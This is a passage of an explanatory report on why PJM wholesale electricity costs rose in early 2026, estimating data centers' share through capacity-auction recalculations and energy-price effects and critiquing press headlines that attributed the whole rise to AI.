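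Data centers run around the clock, so they should add about the same number of megawatts at night as during the day. But from January 1 to March 3, average load rose by 1,196 MW in peak hours (weekday daytime and evening) and by 4,325 MW at other times, according to Monitoring Analytics. Data centers alone would not produce such a large gap. Fern's first two days fell on a weekend, which counts as off-peak, and the closures that followed reduced weekday demand. Data centers could still account for a good part of the underlying growth.

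PJM expected demand to reach 147,000 MW on January 27. It attributed about 2,000 MW of the increase over the record set a year earlier to colder weather and about 2,000 MW to load growth. The load growth figure covers all kinds of customers and is only about 1.4 percent of the previous record.

### How data centers could raise energy prices

Data centers could raise prices by making PJM rely on costlier power plants, by increasing demand for gas, and by congesting the transmission lines into areas where many of them are located.

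A data center can raise the price by adding enough demand that a more expensive plant has to run. In the earlier auction example, plants offered 60 MW at $20, 50 MW at $45 and 50 MW at $200. Suppose a data center uses 10 MW in both a mild winter and a cold one. In the mild winter, other customers use 90 MW, and the price is $45 with or without the data center. In the cold winter, other customers use 105 MW, so the data center brings the total to 115 MW and raises the price from $45 to $200.

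The data center used the same amount of power in both winters, but its effect on the price rose from nothing to $155. Data centers could therefore have contributed more to the rise than the year-on-year growth in their load alone would account for. PJM was already serving thousands of megawatts of data centers in early 2025, and those same data centers may have cost other customers much more in early 2026. Cold weather was equally necessary, since the price would have been $45 without it too. When two causes combine like this, there is no single correct way to divide the increase between them.

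Extra electricity demand could raise energy prices by increasing demand for gas. If gas plants supply an extra 1,000 MW around the clock, they burn about 192,000 MMBtu more gas a day. That is a little under 2 percent of the roughly 10.6 million MMBtu a day that the monitor found PJM's gas plants bought during Fern. The increase would hardly matter in an ordinary week, but with pipelines full and buyers already paying $100, it could raise the gas price for every marginal gas plant.

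**Congestion near Northern Virginia.** PJM's Dominion zone includes Data Center Alley, a cluster of data centers in Northern Virginia. On January 25, power flowed heavily into the zone from the west, and PJM ran out of free ways to relieve the lines. Around midday, 14 of the 18 transmission limits affecting prices had reached the $2,000 penalty. PJM paid customers in the Dominion, Baltimore and Pepco (Washington, DC) zones to cut their use.

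PJM attributed the heavy flows to high demand in those three zones and to its efforts to save fuel. That demand includes homes with electric heating and data centers, which don't shut down for a snowstorm as schools and offices do. PJM also mentioned long-running maintenance that limited a transformer in the area. These explanations don't show what share was due to data centers, but in the example of the city, reducing demand by slightly more than 20 MW would have kept the price at $300 instead of $2,050.

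Later events make this third route look more important. Over the first half of 2026, the penalty factor overtook fuel as the largest contributor to the rise in the energy price, accounting for 45.3 percent of it compared with 34.9 percent for fuel. Combining the half-year and first-quarter figures suggests that from April to June, fuel added nothing to the year-on-year rise, while the penalty factor still added about $9 per megawatt-hour. Gas prices had settled after the storm, but lines kept overloading. The monitor reports several hours of overloads on 230-kilovolt lines in Data Center Alley on May 26. This is the most direct evidence connecting data centers with high energy prices in 2026, but it comes from after the first quarter. PJM was also using lowered limits in about three-quarters of the half-year's overloads at that voltage.

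### Why the fuel share does not settle the question

The monitor's table breaks down what set the price, but not why demand was high enough for a particular plant or overloaded power line to set it. Fuel has the largest share and data centers have no entry, but that doesn't show that data centers had little to do with the rise.

The gas plant that set a price of $40 when gas cost $4 burned 8 MMBtu per megawatt-hour. If demand grows and PJM has to turn to an older plant that burns 12, the price rises to $56, with gas still at $4 and other costs still at $8. The monitor would record the $16 increase under fuel, even though demand caused all of it. The penalty factor is ambiguous in the same way, because a line can overload after a plant breaks down, after PJM lowers the line's limit, or after customers on the far side use more power.

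The table is not evidence of a large data center effect either. Gas at more than $100 would have raised prices sharply with or without data centers. To find their share, someone would have to rerun PJM's market for the quarter without data centers, adjusting gas prices and line flows to match. The monitor does something similar for capacity auctions. In July, it recalculated the total cost of wholesale power without data centers but changed only the capacity part, according to Monitoring Analytics.

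### Estimates from other grids

Three models from autumn 2026 do estimate how data centers affect energy prices, but on other grids.

*Impact of Data Center Load on Co-Optimized Generation and Transmission Expansion Planning* (2026) uses a small test grid with 24 connection points. The model chooses which plants and lines to build, then calculates the energy price at each point. Adding 500 MW of constant data center load raises the average price by 45.2 percent, from $29.76 to $43.20 per megawatt-hour, even though the model builds a new 400 MW gas plant in response. The increase varies considerably by location, and the price levels depend on which investments the model is allowed to make. Relative to the size of the grid, 500 MW is also a far larger addition than PJM saw in a year.

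The second model covers Texas, which has its own grid. *AI for AI* (2026) finds that the average wholesale price would roughly double within a decade if data centers grew at the pace the Texas grid operator projects and nobody built new supply. The range of outcomes is wide because both data centers and power plants arrive in large blocks at uncertain times. The assumption of no new supply makes the result closer to a warning than a forecast, although the assumption is more realistic over a single winter, when there is no time to build anything.

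*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026), which is also about Texas, finds that households there pay more for data centers through wholesale prices than through the cost of strengthening the grid. It cites a US Energy Information Administration projection that data center growth could raise Texas wholesale prices by nearly 80 percent by 2027 if demand is high.

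All three support the view that data centers can raise energy prices substantially when supply doesn't keep up. But they are poor guides to the size of the effect in PJM in early 2026. They model years of growth or a very large addition to a small grid, while PJM's average load grew by 3.1 percent from all causes. Texas also has no capacity market like PJM's, so plants there depend more on high energy prices to recover their costs.

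## How does the monitor estimate what data centers add to capacity costs?

The monitor publishes a dollar estimate of the data center effect for capacity, but not for energy. It recalculates each auction with data centers removed from PJM's load forecast and counts the difference in cost as their effect. Over the last four auctions, the difference was $29.4 billion, or 46.2 percent of capacity charges, according to Monitoring Analytics.

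The monitor estimates that data centers added about $9.3 billion to capacity costs over the full 2025/2026 delivery year, whose auction set the capacity prices of early 2026. Its estimates for the three later auctions are smaller, mostly because of negotiated limits on the auction price, even though PJM expected far more data centers by then.

### The calculation step by step

After the 2025/2026 auction, the monitor published a series of reports, Parts A to G, that recalculated the result under different assumptions. Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025), which covers price caps, shows how the method works. The monitor changes one or more inputs and clears the auction again as if "everything else had remained the same". Part G, from June 2025, applies the same kind of analysis to data centers, according to a summary by the American Public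 Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities.

For 2025/2026, the calculation runs as follows:

1. **Start with the actual auction.** PJM bought capacity worth $14.69 billion.
2. **Remove data centers from the peak load forecast.** The forecast included 7,927 MW of data center load, about 5 percent of the total.
3. **Recalculate the reliability requirement.** PJM multiplies the forecast peak by a factor that adds the reserve margin and converts the result to unforced megawatts. The factor was 0.938, so removing 7,927 MW lowers the requirement by about 7,400 MW, from roughly 133,700 MW to 126,300 MW.
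4. **Redraw the demand curve.** For 2025/2026, the maximum price applied up to 98.9 percent of the requirement, and the price reached zero at 106.8 percent. When the requirement falls, the whole curve moves with it.
5. **Clear the same offers again.** The lower curve meets the sellers' offers at a lower price.
6. **Subtract the new cost from the actual cost.** Without data centers, the auction would have cost about $5.35 billion. The difference, about $9.33 billion, is the data center effect.

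The megawatt figures in the third step are approximate, because they come from a forecast that PJM updated slightly after the auction.

PJM's forecasting method makes the second step easier, because anyone with its data center forecast can subtract it from the total load forecast. PJM (2026) explained in slides from February that it takes data centers out of the historical load data, projects the remaining load forward, and then adds a separate forecast for all data centers.

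Recalculating an auction is not unusual. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) has an appendix that simulates the auction without its price limits. The monitor wants PJM to hold a separate auction for data centers after buying capacity for everyone else. The monitor's recalculated cost without data centers is roughly what the main auction would have cost under that proposal.

### A small example

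Suppose a region has four power plants, and each owner offers capacity at the lowest daily price it will accept:

| Plant | Capacity | Offer per MW-day | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 50 MW | $0 | 50 MW |
| Gas | 30 MW | $40 | 80 MW |
| Coal | 15 MW | $100 | 95 MW |
| Old oil turbine | 5 MW | $300 | 100 MW |

The region needs 98 MW, including 5 MW for data centers. In this simplified example, it buys exactly that amount instead of using a sloping demand curve. It has to buy from the oil turbine to reach 98 MW, so every seller receives $300 per MW and the total cost is $29,400 a day.

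Without data centers, the region needs only 93 MW. The coal plant then sets the price at $100, and the total cost is $9,300. Removing about 5 percent of demand cuts the cost by 68 percent, or $20,100 a day, which is the data center effect.

Only $1,500 of that pays for the data centers' own capacity, which is 5 MW at the $300 price. The other $18,600 comes from other customers, who pay $200 more per megawatt for the 93 MW they need in both cases.

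The result depends heavily on how close demand is to the expensive offers. If the region needed 90 MW with data centers and 85 MW without them, the coal plant would set the price both times. The same 5 MW of data centers would then add only $500 a day.

Bowring made a similar point at a March 2026 event, recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Why Are Electricity Prices Rising in the US* (2026). He said PJM has no surplus capacity, so one more megawatt of demand means paying for a new turbine, whose cost sets the price for everybody.

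### Why the effect was so large in 2025/2026

The real auction for 2025/2026 was even tighter than the example. Sellers offered 135,692 MW, according to PJM's *2026/2027 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025), and PJM bought all but about 8 MW.

With so little capacity left over, the price depended mostly on where supply fell on the demand curve. The steepest part of the curve covered only about 3,600 MW, and removing data centers moves the curve by about 7,400 MW, roughly twice that range. On the new curve, PJM would pay nothing for capacity beyond about 134,900 MW, slightly less than it actually bought, so the price would have fallen until some owners were no longer willing to sell.

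The monitor's $5.35 billion implies an average price of roughly $110 per MW-day. The actual auction averaged about $297, including the more expensive Baltimore and Dominion zones.

As in the example, most of the $9.3 billion comes from other customers paying a higher price for capacity they needed anyway. At the average auction price, the capacity for 7,927 MW of data centers would cost about $0.8 billion a year. At Dominion's higher price, it would cost somewhat more, but still only around a tenth of the total.

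The estimate is the increase in the cost of the whole auction, so it includes this $0.8 billion. At Brookings, Bowring described the three-auction total as additional costs "for everyone else", which slightly overstates what other customers pay. The overstatement would be smaller if some of the forecast data centers never opened, because they would not pay a share.

### What the monitor holds fixed

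The monitor assumes that owners would have offered the same plants at the same prices if PJM had expected no data centers. It also does not change PJM's other inputs, such as the prices on the demand curve. In Part F, for example, it keeps the reserve margin at 17.8 percent even in scenarios that give gas plants more credit for their winter output.

Keeping the offers fixed is reasonable for a single auction held less than a year before delivery, because owners had little time to build anything and had to offer most existing plants. The assumption is less realistic over four auctions. Without data centers, prices would have been lower for several years, and some owners would probably have closed plants that in reality stayed open. Capacity would then have been scarcer than the monitor assumes, and data centers' effect on capacity costs would be smaller than it estimates.

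Removing data centers could also raise or lower the required reserve margin. They use power more steadily than homes do, so removing them would change the pattern of demand as well as its peak.

Each calculation also uses the rules of its own auction, and those rules changed. For 2025/2026, PJM did not count plants it was keeping open past their planned retirement, and it let some types of generator stay out of the auction. For 2026/2027, according to *2026/2027 BRA Auction Results* (Langbein, 2025), PJM added 1,637 MW from the plants it was keeping open, required all generators to make offers, and applied a price cap of $329.17 and a price floor of $177.24 per MW-day.

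The estimates therefore differ for reasons other than data centers. They also can't be added to the monitor's estimates for other causes, such as how PJM counted plants. Part F describes the results of separate scenarios as "not strictly additive", because two changes made together can have more or less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

The monitor gives many of its results to the dollar, such as its estimate of $7,271,197,971 for 2026/2027. That precision comes from the calculation and doesn't indicate how certain the estimate is. In Part F, the monitor calls its results estimates and says that even those based on assumptions are correct in "direction and order of magnitude".

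### Data center load in the forecasts

The monitor divides data center load into embedded load, which is already in the historical data behind PJM's forecast, and above-embedded load, which PJM adds for new data centers and for growth at existing ones. If data centers in an area have been using 100 MW and PJM expects them to use 300 MW, then 100 MW is embedded and the other 200 MW is above-embedded.

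Monitoring Analytics gives these figures for the four auctions:

| Delivery year | PJM forecast used | All data center load | Above-embedded load | Monitor's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | 2024 | 7,927 MW | 4,654 MW | Part G, June 2025 |
| 2026/2027 | 2025 | 11,993 MW | 7,892 MW | Part A, October 2025 |
| 2027/2028 | 2025 | 17,071 MW | 13,018 MW | Part A, January 2026 |
| 2028/2029 | 2026 | 21,470 MW | 16,436 MW | Results presented July 2026 |

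Total data center load in the forecast grew by 13,543 MW between the 2025/2026 and 2028/2029 auctions. Most of that growth was above-embedded load, as embedded load rose only from 3,273 MW to 5,034 MW.

Data centers made up about 10 percent of the forecast peak for the 2027/2028 auction, twice their share for 2025/2026. The auctions for 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 both used PJM's 2025 forecast, so the increase of about 5,000 MW between them reflects another year of expected growth rather than a revised forecast.

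### The four estimates

The headline $29.4 billion is the sum of the four auction effects. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars for the full delivery year:

| Delivery year | Actual cost | Cost without data centers | Data center effect | Increase due to data centers | Share of actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | $14.7 | $5.4 | $9.3 | 174% | 63.5% |
| 2026/2027 | $16.1 | $8.9 | $7.3 | 82.1% | 45.1% |
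| 2027/2028 | $16.4 | $9.9 | $6.5 | 65.5% | 39.6% |
| 2028/2029 | $16.4 | $10.1 | $6.3 | 62% | 38.2% |
| All four | $63.6 | $34.2 | $29.4 | 86% | 46.2% |

The effects for 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 come directly from Monitoring Analytics' annual report. The report gives a total of $23.1 billion for the first three auctions, which leaves $9.3 billion for 2025/2026. Bowring gave the 2028/2029 estimate to Utility Dive in July 2026, shortly after the auction, and said a full analysis would follow within weeks.

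Data centers' total effect on auction costs fell by about a third over the four auctions, while data center load nearly tripled. Each megawatt of that load added about $1.2 million to the cost of the 2025/2026 auction and about $0.3 million to the cost of the 2028/2029 auction. PJM bought less capacity than it required in each of the last three auctions, according to the monitor for the first two and PJM itself for the third. Price limits kept much of that shortage out of the dollar figures, so the decline doesn't mean data centers had become easier to supply.

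### Why the same result can be 82 percent or 45 percent

The monitor's annual report describes the 2026/2027 effect as an increase of 82.1 percent in capacity market revenues. The same effect is also 45 percent of the total cost. Both figures are correct, but they compare the $7.27 billion with different amounts:

- **Increase over the cost without data centers:** $7.27 billion ÷ $8.85 billion = 82.1 percent
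- **Share of the actual cost:** $7.27 billion ÷ $16.12 billion = 45.1 percent

The gap between the two percentages widens as the effect grows. For 2025/2026, data centers increased the cost by 174 percent and accounted for 63.5 percent of the actual cost. The share stays below 100 percent as long as the recalculated auction still costs something, but the increase has no such limit.

An increase can be converted into a share with a short formula:

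share of actual cost = increase ÷ (1 + increase)

For 2026/2027, this gives 0.821 ÷ 1.821, or 45.1 percent of the auction's total cost. Data centers raised that cost by 82 percent, not 45 percent.

The press has also used the 45 percent figure for a different measure. In January 2026, Utility Dive reported that data centers accounted for $21.3 billion, or 45 percent, of the $47.2 billion cost of three auctions. That amount covers only forecast load above what existing data centers used. All data center load, existing and forecast, added $23.1 billion, or 49 percent. According to the Brookings transcript, Bowring said the $23 billion was about 40 percent of the cost of capacity. That share matches the latest of the three auctions but is too low for all three together.

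### How the price cap shrinks the later estimates

The price cap limits the actual cost of an auction, so it also limits how much of that cost the monitor can attribute to data centers. The cap comes from an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro, who had complained to FERC in December 2024 that PJM's maximum price was too high.

In the small example, data centers raised the cost from $9,300 to $29,400 a day. If the region caps the price at $200 per MW, the owner of the oil turbine won't sell, so the region buys only the other 95 MW, for $19,000. The increase from data centers falls from $20,100 to $9,700, and the region is 3 MW short of what it needs.

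If data centers needed 15 MW instead of 5 MW, the region would still buy 95 MW at $200. The estimated effect would stay at $9,700, but the shortage would grow to 13 MW. Once the price reaches the cap, more data center demand makes the grid less reliable without making the auction more expensive.

Part F shows the same thing with real offers. The monitor recalculated the 2025/2026 auction with 5 percent more load and several different caps:

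| Maximum price per MW-day | Auction cost with 5 percent more load | Change from the actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | $12.4 billion | −$2.3 billion |
| $300 | $14.9 billion | +$0.2 billion |
| $325 | $16.1 billion | +$1.4 billion |
| About $499, which PJM had proposed | $24.8 billion | +$10.1 billion |

In the first three rows, the cost is almost exactly the cap multiplied by all the capacity that sellers had offered. The extra load pushed the price up to the cap, and after that only the cap mattered. (The $499 is the maximum for the region as a whole, and some zones had higher ones.)

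The monitor has also calculated what two of the later auctions would have cost on PJM's proposed demand curve without the negotiated limits. Combining those totals with its estimates of the cost without data centers gives a rough idea of how large the effects would have been:

| Delivery year | Actual cost | Cost without price limits | Cost without data centers | Published effect | Rough effect without the cap |
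|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/2027 | $16.1 billion | $19.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $7.3 billion | $10.4 billion |
| 2027/2028 | $16.4 billion | $26.3 billion | $9.9 billion | $6.5 billion | $16.4 billion |

The last column, which is not the monitor's own estimate, assumes that lifting the cap would not change the cost without data centers. This is likely, because prices in that case would have been well below the cap. On this basis, the effect would have risen with data center load, from $9.3 billion to $10.4 billion and then $16.4 billion. The cap reduced the cost of the two auctions by about $13.1 billion in total, and reduced the estimates for them by the same amount.

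Without the cap, the 2027/2028 auction would have cost $9.9 billion more, an increase of 60.4 percent over the actual cost. Utility Dive reported the same dollar amount but called it a 38 percent increase, which is its share of what the auction would have cost without the cap.

This report has no comparable total from the monitor for the 2028/2029 auction, but the cap affected that auction too. PJM reported that the price reached the cap and that PJM bought 6,831 MW less than the reliability requirement.

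The cap has varied slightly from auction to auction. PJM calculates it by dividing a fixed $256.75 per megawatt of a new gas turbine's full output by the share of that output it counts as reliable. Shares of 79, 78 and 77 percent give caps of $325.00, $329.17 and $333.44, and the last three auctions cleared at those prices. The monitor had argued for a fixed cap of $325.

### The price floor matters too

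The published effect fell between 2025/2026 and 2026/2027 because the cost without data centers rose more than the actual cost did. The cost without data centers rose from $5.4 billion to $8.9 billion, while the actual cost rose from $14.7 billion to $16.1 billion. Since the actual cost rose, the cap can't explain why the effect fell.

The price floor is a likely reason. Under PJM's version of the agreement, the demand curve goes flat at the floor, so PJM keeps buying at that price however much capacity sellers offer. Sellers offered 135,192 MW for 2026/2027. If PJM had bought all of it at the floor of $177.24, the auction would have cost about $8.75 billion, close to the monitor's $8.85 billion.

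This suggests that, without data centers, the 2026/2027 price would have fallen to the floor or close to it. There was no floor for 2025/2026, and the monitor's result implies a price of around $110 for that year without data centers. If the floor held the 2026/2027 price up, the effect of data centers without any price limits would be larger than the $10.4 billion in the table.

The agreement's cap reduces the monitor's estimate by lowering the cost with data centers, and its floor can reduce the estimate further by raising the cost without them. Neither limit applied to the $9.3 billion estimate for 2025/2026, so it is not directly comparable with the three later estimates.

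### What counts as a data center

The monitor's estimates cover all data centers in PJM's load forecast, whether they train AI models, store company records or stream video. The monitor does not publish separate figures for AI's megawatts or dollar effects.

PJM's forecasts also include other large customers, but the monitor's estimates cover only the data center load. In late 2024, according to Monitoring Analytics, utilities asked PJM to add data center and new industrial load in 11 transmission zones, mostly in the Dominion and American Electric Power zones.

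The lack of a separate figure for AI is not unusual. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) found that no public utility forecast tracked AI load separately. A newer forecast by the consultants Stover and Patria, *PJM Data Center Capacity & Peak Demand Forecast* (2026), models AI and other data centers separately, but it begins in 2027 and so doesn't cover the load behind the capacity prices of early 2026.

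Even a reliable figure for AI's share of data center load would not give its share of the cost, because the cost does not rise in proportion to load. Suppose 3 MW of the data center load in the small example is for AI and 2 MW is for other computing. Removing only the AI load brings demand down to 95 MW, so the region no longer needs the oil turbine and saves $19,900 a day. Removing only the other 2 MW leaves demand at 96 MW, so the region still needs the turbine and saves only $600 a day.

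AI makes up 60 percent of the data center load in this example, but removing it eliminates 99 percent of the data center effect. If the numbers were reversed, AI would appear to have almost no effect. To estimate AI's share of the $9.3 billion, the monitor would have to rerun the 2025/2026 auction with only the AI load removed.

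## How much of the first-quarter rise do data centers explain?

Data centers explain about 18 percent of the first-quarter rise, or about $10.80 of the $58.75 increase per megawatt-hour, counting only what they added to capacity costs. Any effect they had on energy prices would be additional, and the monitor has not quantified it.

The $10.80 is calculated from the monitor's numbers, and the monitor did not announce it. Neither the May press release nor the April slides from Monitoring Analytics give a dollar amount for the data center effect from January to March. The monitor later gave dollar amounts for the first half of 2026 and for January to July, and both can be used to check the method.

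### From a yearly estimate to a quarterly one

The monitor's $9.33 billion estimate for the 2025/2026 auction covers the whole delivery year, and January to March made up 90 of that year's 365 days.

- **Effect per day:** $9.33 billion ÷ 365 = about $25.6 million
- **Effect over the quarter:** $25.6 million × 90 = about $2.3 billion
- **Effect per megawatt-hour:** $2.3 billion ÷ 213.2 million MWh = $10.79

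Spreading a year's cost evenly across its days works well for capacity, since capacity charges in the April slides come to about $43.4 million a day in January, February and March. It would work poorly for energy, which cost about $403 million a day in January and $84 million a day in March.

On this estimate, data centers accounted for 61 percent of what customers paid for capacity in the quarter and 76 percent of the increase in capacity costs. Without them, capacity would have cost about $7 per megawatt-hour, still nearly twice the $3.57 it cost a year earlier. That fits the monitor's statement that data centers did not cause all of the increase.

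The total cost of wholesale power would have been about $125.74 per megawatt-hour instead of $136.53. It would still have risen by 62 percent.

### Three percentages for one effect

The same $10.79 can appear as 8, 14 or 18 percent, depending on what it is compared with. If a monthly bill rises from $100 to $150 and $10 of the increase is a new fee, that fee equals 7 percent of the new bill, 20 percent of the increase and 10 percent of the old bill.

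For data centers in the first quarter, the equivalents are:

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the total cost did they account for? | $10.79 ÷ $136.53 | 7.9% |
| What share of the rise did they account for? | $10.79 ÷ $58.75 | 18.4% |
| How much would they have raised the total on their own? | $10.79 ÷ $77.78 | 13.9% |

The last row is comparable to the 75.5 percent rise in the headlines. Data centers contributed about 14 of those 75.5 percentage points through capacity costs. The other 62 or so came from everything else, including any effect data centers had on energy prices.

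The percentages the monitor published are shares of the total cost, like the first row. Howland (2026) used one of them in an August headline, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far*. The figure is correct, but a reader who remembers that costs rose 46 percent over the same months could easily mistake it for a share of the increase.

### Does the method match the monitor's figures?

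In July, Monitoring Analytics told PJM's members that wholesale power would have cost $103.40 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026 without data centers, compared with the actual $114.50, a difference it put at $11.11. In August, it estimated that the January-to-July price would have been $106.05 without data centers, $10.48 less than the actual $116.53. Both estimates cover only capacity. MyChesCo notes that the half-year figure excludes any effect on energy and transmission costs.

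Both periods span two delivery years. January to May fell in 2025/2026, when data centers added $9.33 billion a year, and June and July fell in 2026/2027, when they added $7.27 billion. Applying the daily method separately to the months in each delivery year gives $11.01 for the half-year and $10.43 for the seven months, both within 1 percent of the monitor's figures.

The small gap seems to come from the calendar. If each month counts as one-twelfth of a year, however many days it has, the results move almost exactly onto the monitor's:

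| Period in 2026 | Monitor's figure | Calculated by days | Calculated by months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | None in the release or slides | $10.79 | $10.94 |
| January to June | $11.11 | $11.01 | $11.10 |
| January to July | $10.48 | $10.43 | $10.48 |

The monitor would therefore probably get about $10.94 for the first quarter, or 18.6 percent of the rise instead of 18.4 percent, so the choice hardly matters. Counting days is slightly more accurate, because PJM charges for capacity daily and the first quarter is just under a quarter of a year.

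This check confirms the conversion from a yearly amount to a cost per megawatt-hour, but it can't confirm the $9.33 billion itself because the monitor's later figures depend on the same estimate.

The monitor's wording is also slightly misleading. The July slides describe the total cost as increasing by $11.11, or 9.7 percent, "from $103.40", but $11.11 is 10.7 percent of $103.40. The 9.7 percent is a share of the actual cost, $114.50, as is the 9.0 percent in the August slides.

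The calculation leaves out the cost of capacity for utilities that meet their obligations outside the auction, which the monitor includes in the total cost of wholesale power. Data centers accounted for 63.5 percent of the cost of the 2025/2026 auction. Applying that share to the whole $18.34 capacity charge, including these utilities, gives about $11.65 per megawatt-hour, or 20 percent of the rise. The monitor's published figures match the narrower calculation. There is also good reason to prefer it, because utilities outside the auction largely rely on their own plants or on contracts, so a higher auction price doesn't raise their costs in the same way.

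### A tenth of January's rise, two-thirds of March's

Data centers added roughly the same number of dollars each day of the quarter, while the rest of the increase shrank quickly after the winter storm. Their share of the rise therefore changed a great deal from month to month. All amounts are per megawatt-hour:

| Month | Data center effect on capacity | Rise in total cost | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
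| January | $9.97 | $99.66 | 10% |
| February | $10.32 | $49.35 | 21% |
| March | $12.32 | $19.01 | 65% |

The effect per megawatt-hour was largest in March only because customers used less electricity that month.

March's figures alone would support the claim that data centers caused most of the increase in wholesale costs. Without their effect on capacity, March's total would have been about 10 percent higher than a year earlier, instead of 29 percent. January's total more than doubled from a year earlier, but it would have nearly doubled even without that effect.

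The quarterly share is much closer to January's because January accounted for about $8.0 billion of the quarter's $13.0 billion increase. With a milder January, data centers would have cost customers the same amount, but their share of the quarter's rise would have been well above 18 percent.

### What if data centers were already raising costs in early 2025?

The 18 percent figure assumes that data centers added nothing to capacity costs in the first quarter of 2025. That is probably false, because PJM was already serving thousands of megawatts of data centers then, and without them the 2024/2025 auction might have cleared at less than $28.92. Any cost they added in early 2025 was already in the starting cost and should not count toward the rise, so 18 percent probably overstates data centers' share of it.

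The monitor's four estimates begin with 2025/2026, so they don't show how much to subtract for data centers' contribution in early 2025. The amount can't be more than $3.57 per megawatt-hour, the total cost of capacity at the time. Even if data centers had caused all of that cost, they would still account for $7.22 of the rise ($10.79 minus $3.57), or 12 percent of the total.

If we make the less extreme assumption that data centers accounted for 61 percent of capacity costs in both quarters, their share of the rise would be about 15 percent. The true share, counting only capacity costs, is most likely between 12 and 18 percent. The 8 percent share of the total cost doesn't change, because it involves no comparison with 2025.

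The starting point matters much more in the monitor's longer periods. The half-year effect of $11.11 is 29 percent of the half-year rise of $38.34, but data centers had already raised costs in the first half of 2025. June 2025 was in the 2025/2026 delivery year, which had the higher capacity price. On the monitor's estimate, data centers added about $1.94 per megawatt-hour to the cost of the first half of 2025 in that month alone. Subtracting this from the $11.11 lowers the share to 24 percent. Without that adjustment, data centers seem to have become more important after the first quarter.

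The same correction lowers the share for January to July from 28 to 20 percent, because both June and July 2025 had the higher price.

The July 2026 figures don't support a capacity explanation. The total cost rose from $95.79 per megawatt-hour in July 2025 to $124.30 a year later, while data centers' estimated effect on capacity fell from about $9.55 to $7.54, partly because the price cap limited prices in the auction that applied from June. Nearly all of the increase was in energy, and the monitor's estimates don't cover any contribution data centers may have made to it.

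### How large could the full effect be?

Capacity costs limit how much of the rise the published estimates can explain. Even if data centers caused the entire $14.21 increase in capacity costs, that would be only 24 percent of the total rise. Attributing all of the increases in transmission and ancillary services to data centers as well would bring the maximum to 27 percent, but this is implausible because new market rules seem to explain much of the increase in ancillary services. Data centers could account for more than 27 percent only if they also caused some of the $42.90 increase in energy costs.

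Since the monitor has no estimate for energy, the best available approach is to ask what share of the energy rise data centers would need to have caused. The total share follows from a short formula:

share of total rise = ($10.79 + share of energy rise × $42.90) ÷ $58.75

Each additional 10 percent of the energy rise adds about 7 percentage points to the total:

| If data centers caused this share of the energy rise | Energy effect per MWh | Energy and capacity effects together | Share of the total rise |
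|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.00 | $10.79 | 18% |
| 10% | $4.29 | $15.08 | 26% |
| 25% | $10.73 | $21.52 | 37% |
| 43.3% | $18.58 | $29.37 | 50% |
| 100% | $42.90 | $53.69 | 91% |

The figure in the first row is almost certainly lower than the full effect. Data centers used power throughout the winter, including the hours when one more megawatt of demand was most expensive to supply, so their effect on energy prices was more than zero.

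Data centers would explain half of the total rise only if they caused about 43 percent of the energy rise. That share is about $4.0 billion in three months, more than the whole $3.1 billion increase in capacity costs.

Such a large effect isn't impossible, because the grid had so little room to spare during Winter Storm Fern. But gas would have been extremely expensive then anyway. A data center that had already raised energy prices during the January 2025 cold wave contributed to the rise only to the extent that its effect had grown since then. A data center that was still only in PJM's forecast could raise the capacity price, but it couldn't have affected energy prices because it wasn't using any electricity.

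Even if data centers caused the entire increase in capacity costs, they would still have to account for 35 percent of the increase in energy costs to explain half of the total increase. Whether they caused most of it therefore depends mainly on energy, and can't be settled by refining the capacity estimate, which has received nearly all the attention.

### How the headlines compare

Bloomberg reported the monitor's findings on May 14, 2026 under the headline "AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid". In the first sentence of the copy that Energy Connects published, Bloomberg said prices jumped 76 percent "due to rampant demand from data centers". The next day, E&E News ran Marshall's story under the headline "Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices".

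Taken literally, both attribute the whole increase to data centers. But even if data centers had caused the entire energy rise, including the storm's effects, they would account for only 91 percent of the increase, as the last row of the table shows. The rest would have to come from transmission, ancillary services, and the part of the capacity increase that the monitor does not attribute to data centers.

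"Drive" can also mean that data centers were the main cause among several. The headlines would then be right only if data centers had a very large effect on energy prices, and the monitor's dollar figures provide no evidence of such an effect. If the headlines mean only that data centers contributed, they are correct, but then they shouldn't pair "drive" with the 76 percent figure.

Bloomberg's version goes a step further by naming AI, although the monitor's estimates cover data centers of every kind.

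Both articles include details that don't fit well with their headlines. Bloomberg reports that average demand grew by only 3.1 percent. Marshall, citing Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, writes that transmission costs and gas prices have been a chief driver of higher power prices nationally in the past. Neither article mentions that energy made up almost three-quarters of the increase.

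### The $13.8 billion came later

Bloomberg also reported that data center load in "the last two" PJM capacity auctions had increased customers' bills by $13.8 billion. Marshall's article gives this figure as $13 billion. The figure comes from the monitor, but it is unrelated to what customers paid in the first quarter.

When the report came out in May, the two most recent capacity auctions were for 2026/2027 and 2027/2028. The monitor estimates that data centers added about $7.3 billion to the first and $6.5 billion to the second. Customers pay these amounts between June 1, 2026 and May 31, 2028. SBYBiz's *Energy Bills Likely to Tick up Again in 2026*, written after the first of the two auctions, correctly reported that consumers would pay for that capacity over one year beginning in June 2026.

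The $136.53 therefore included none of the $13.8 billion. Customers had also not begun to pay the $13.8 billion when Bloomberg's story appeared, so "increased" should have been "will increase".

The mistake is easy to make because the quarter's total wholesale costs also rose by $13.0 billion, an amount unrelated to E&E's $13 billion. A reader who saw both figures could reasonably conclude that data centers explained the entire increase. Spread over the quarter's electricity use, $13.8 billion would come to about $65 per megawatt-hour, more than the whole rise of $58.75.

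The $13.8 billion covers eight quarters, or about $1.7 billion per quarter. That is less than the $2.3 billion that data centers added to the first quarter through the earlier auction. Both amounts are less than a fifth of the $13.0 billion increase.

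## How much of the estimate rests on data centers not yet built?

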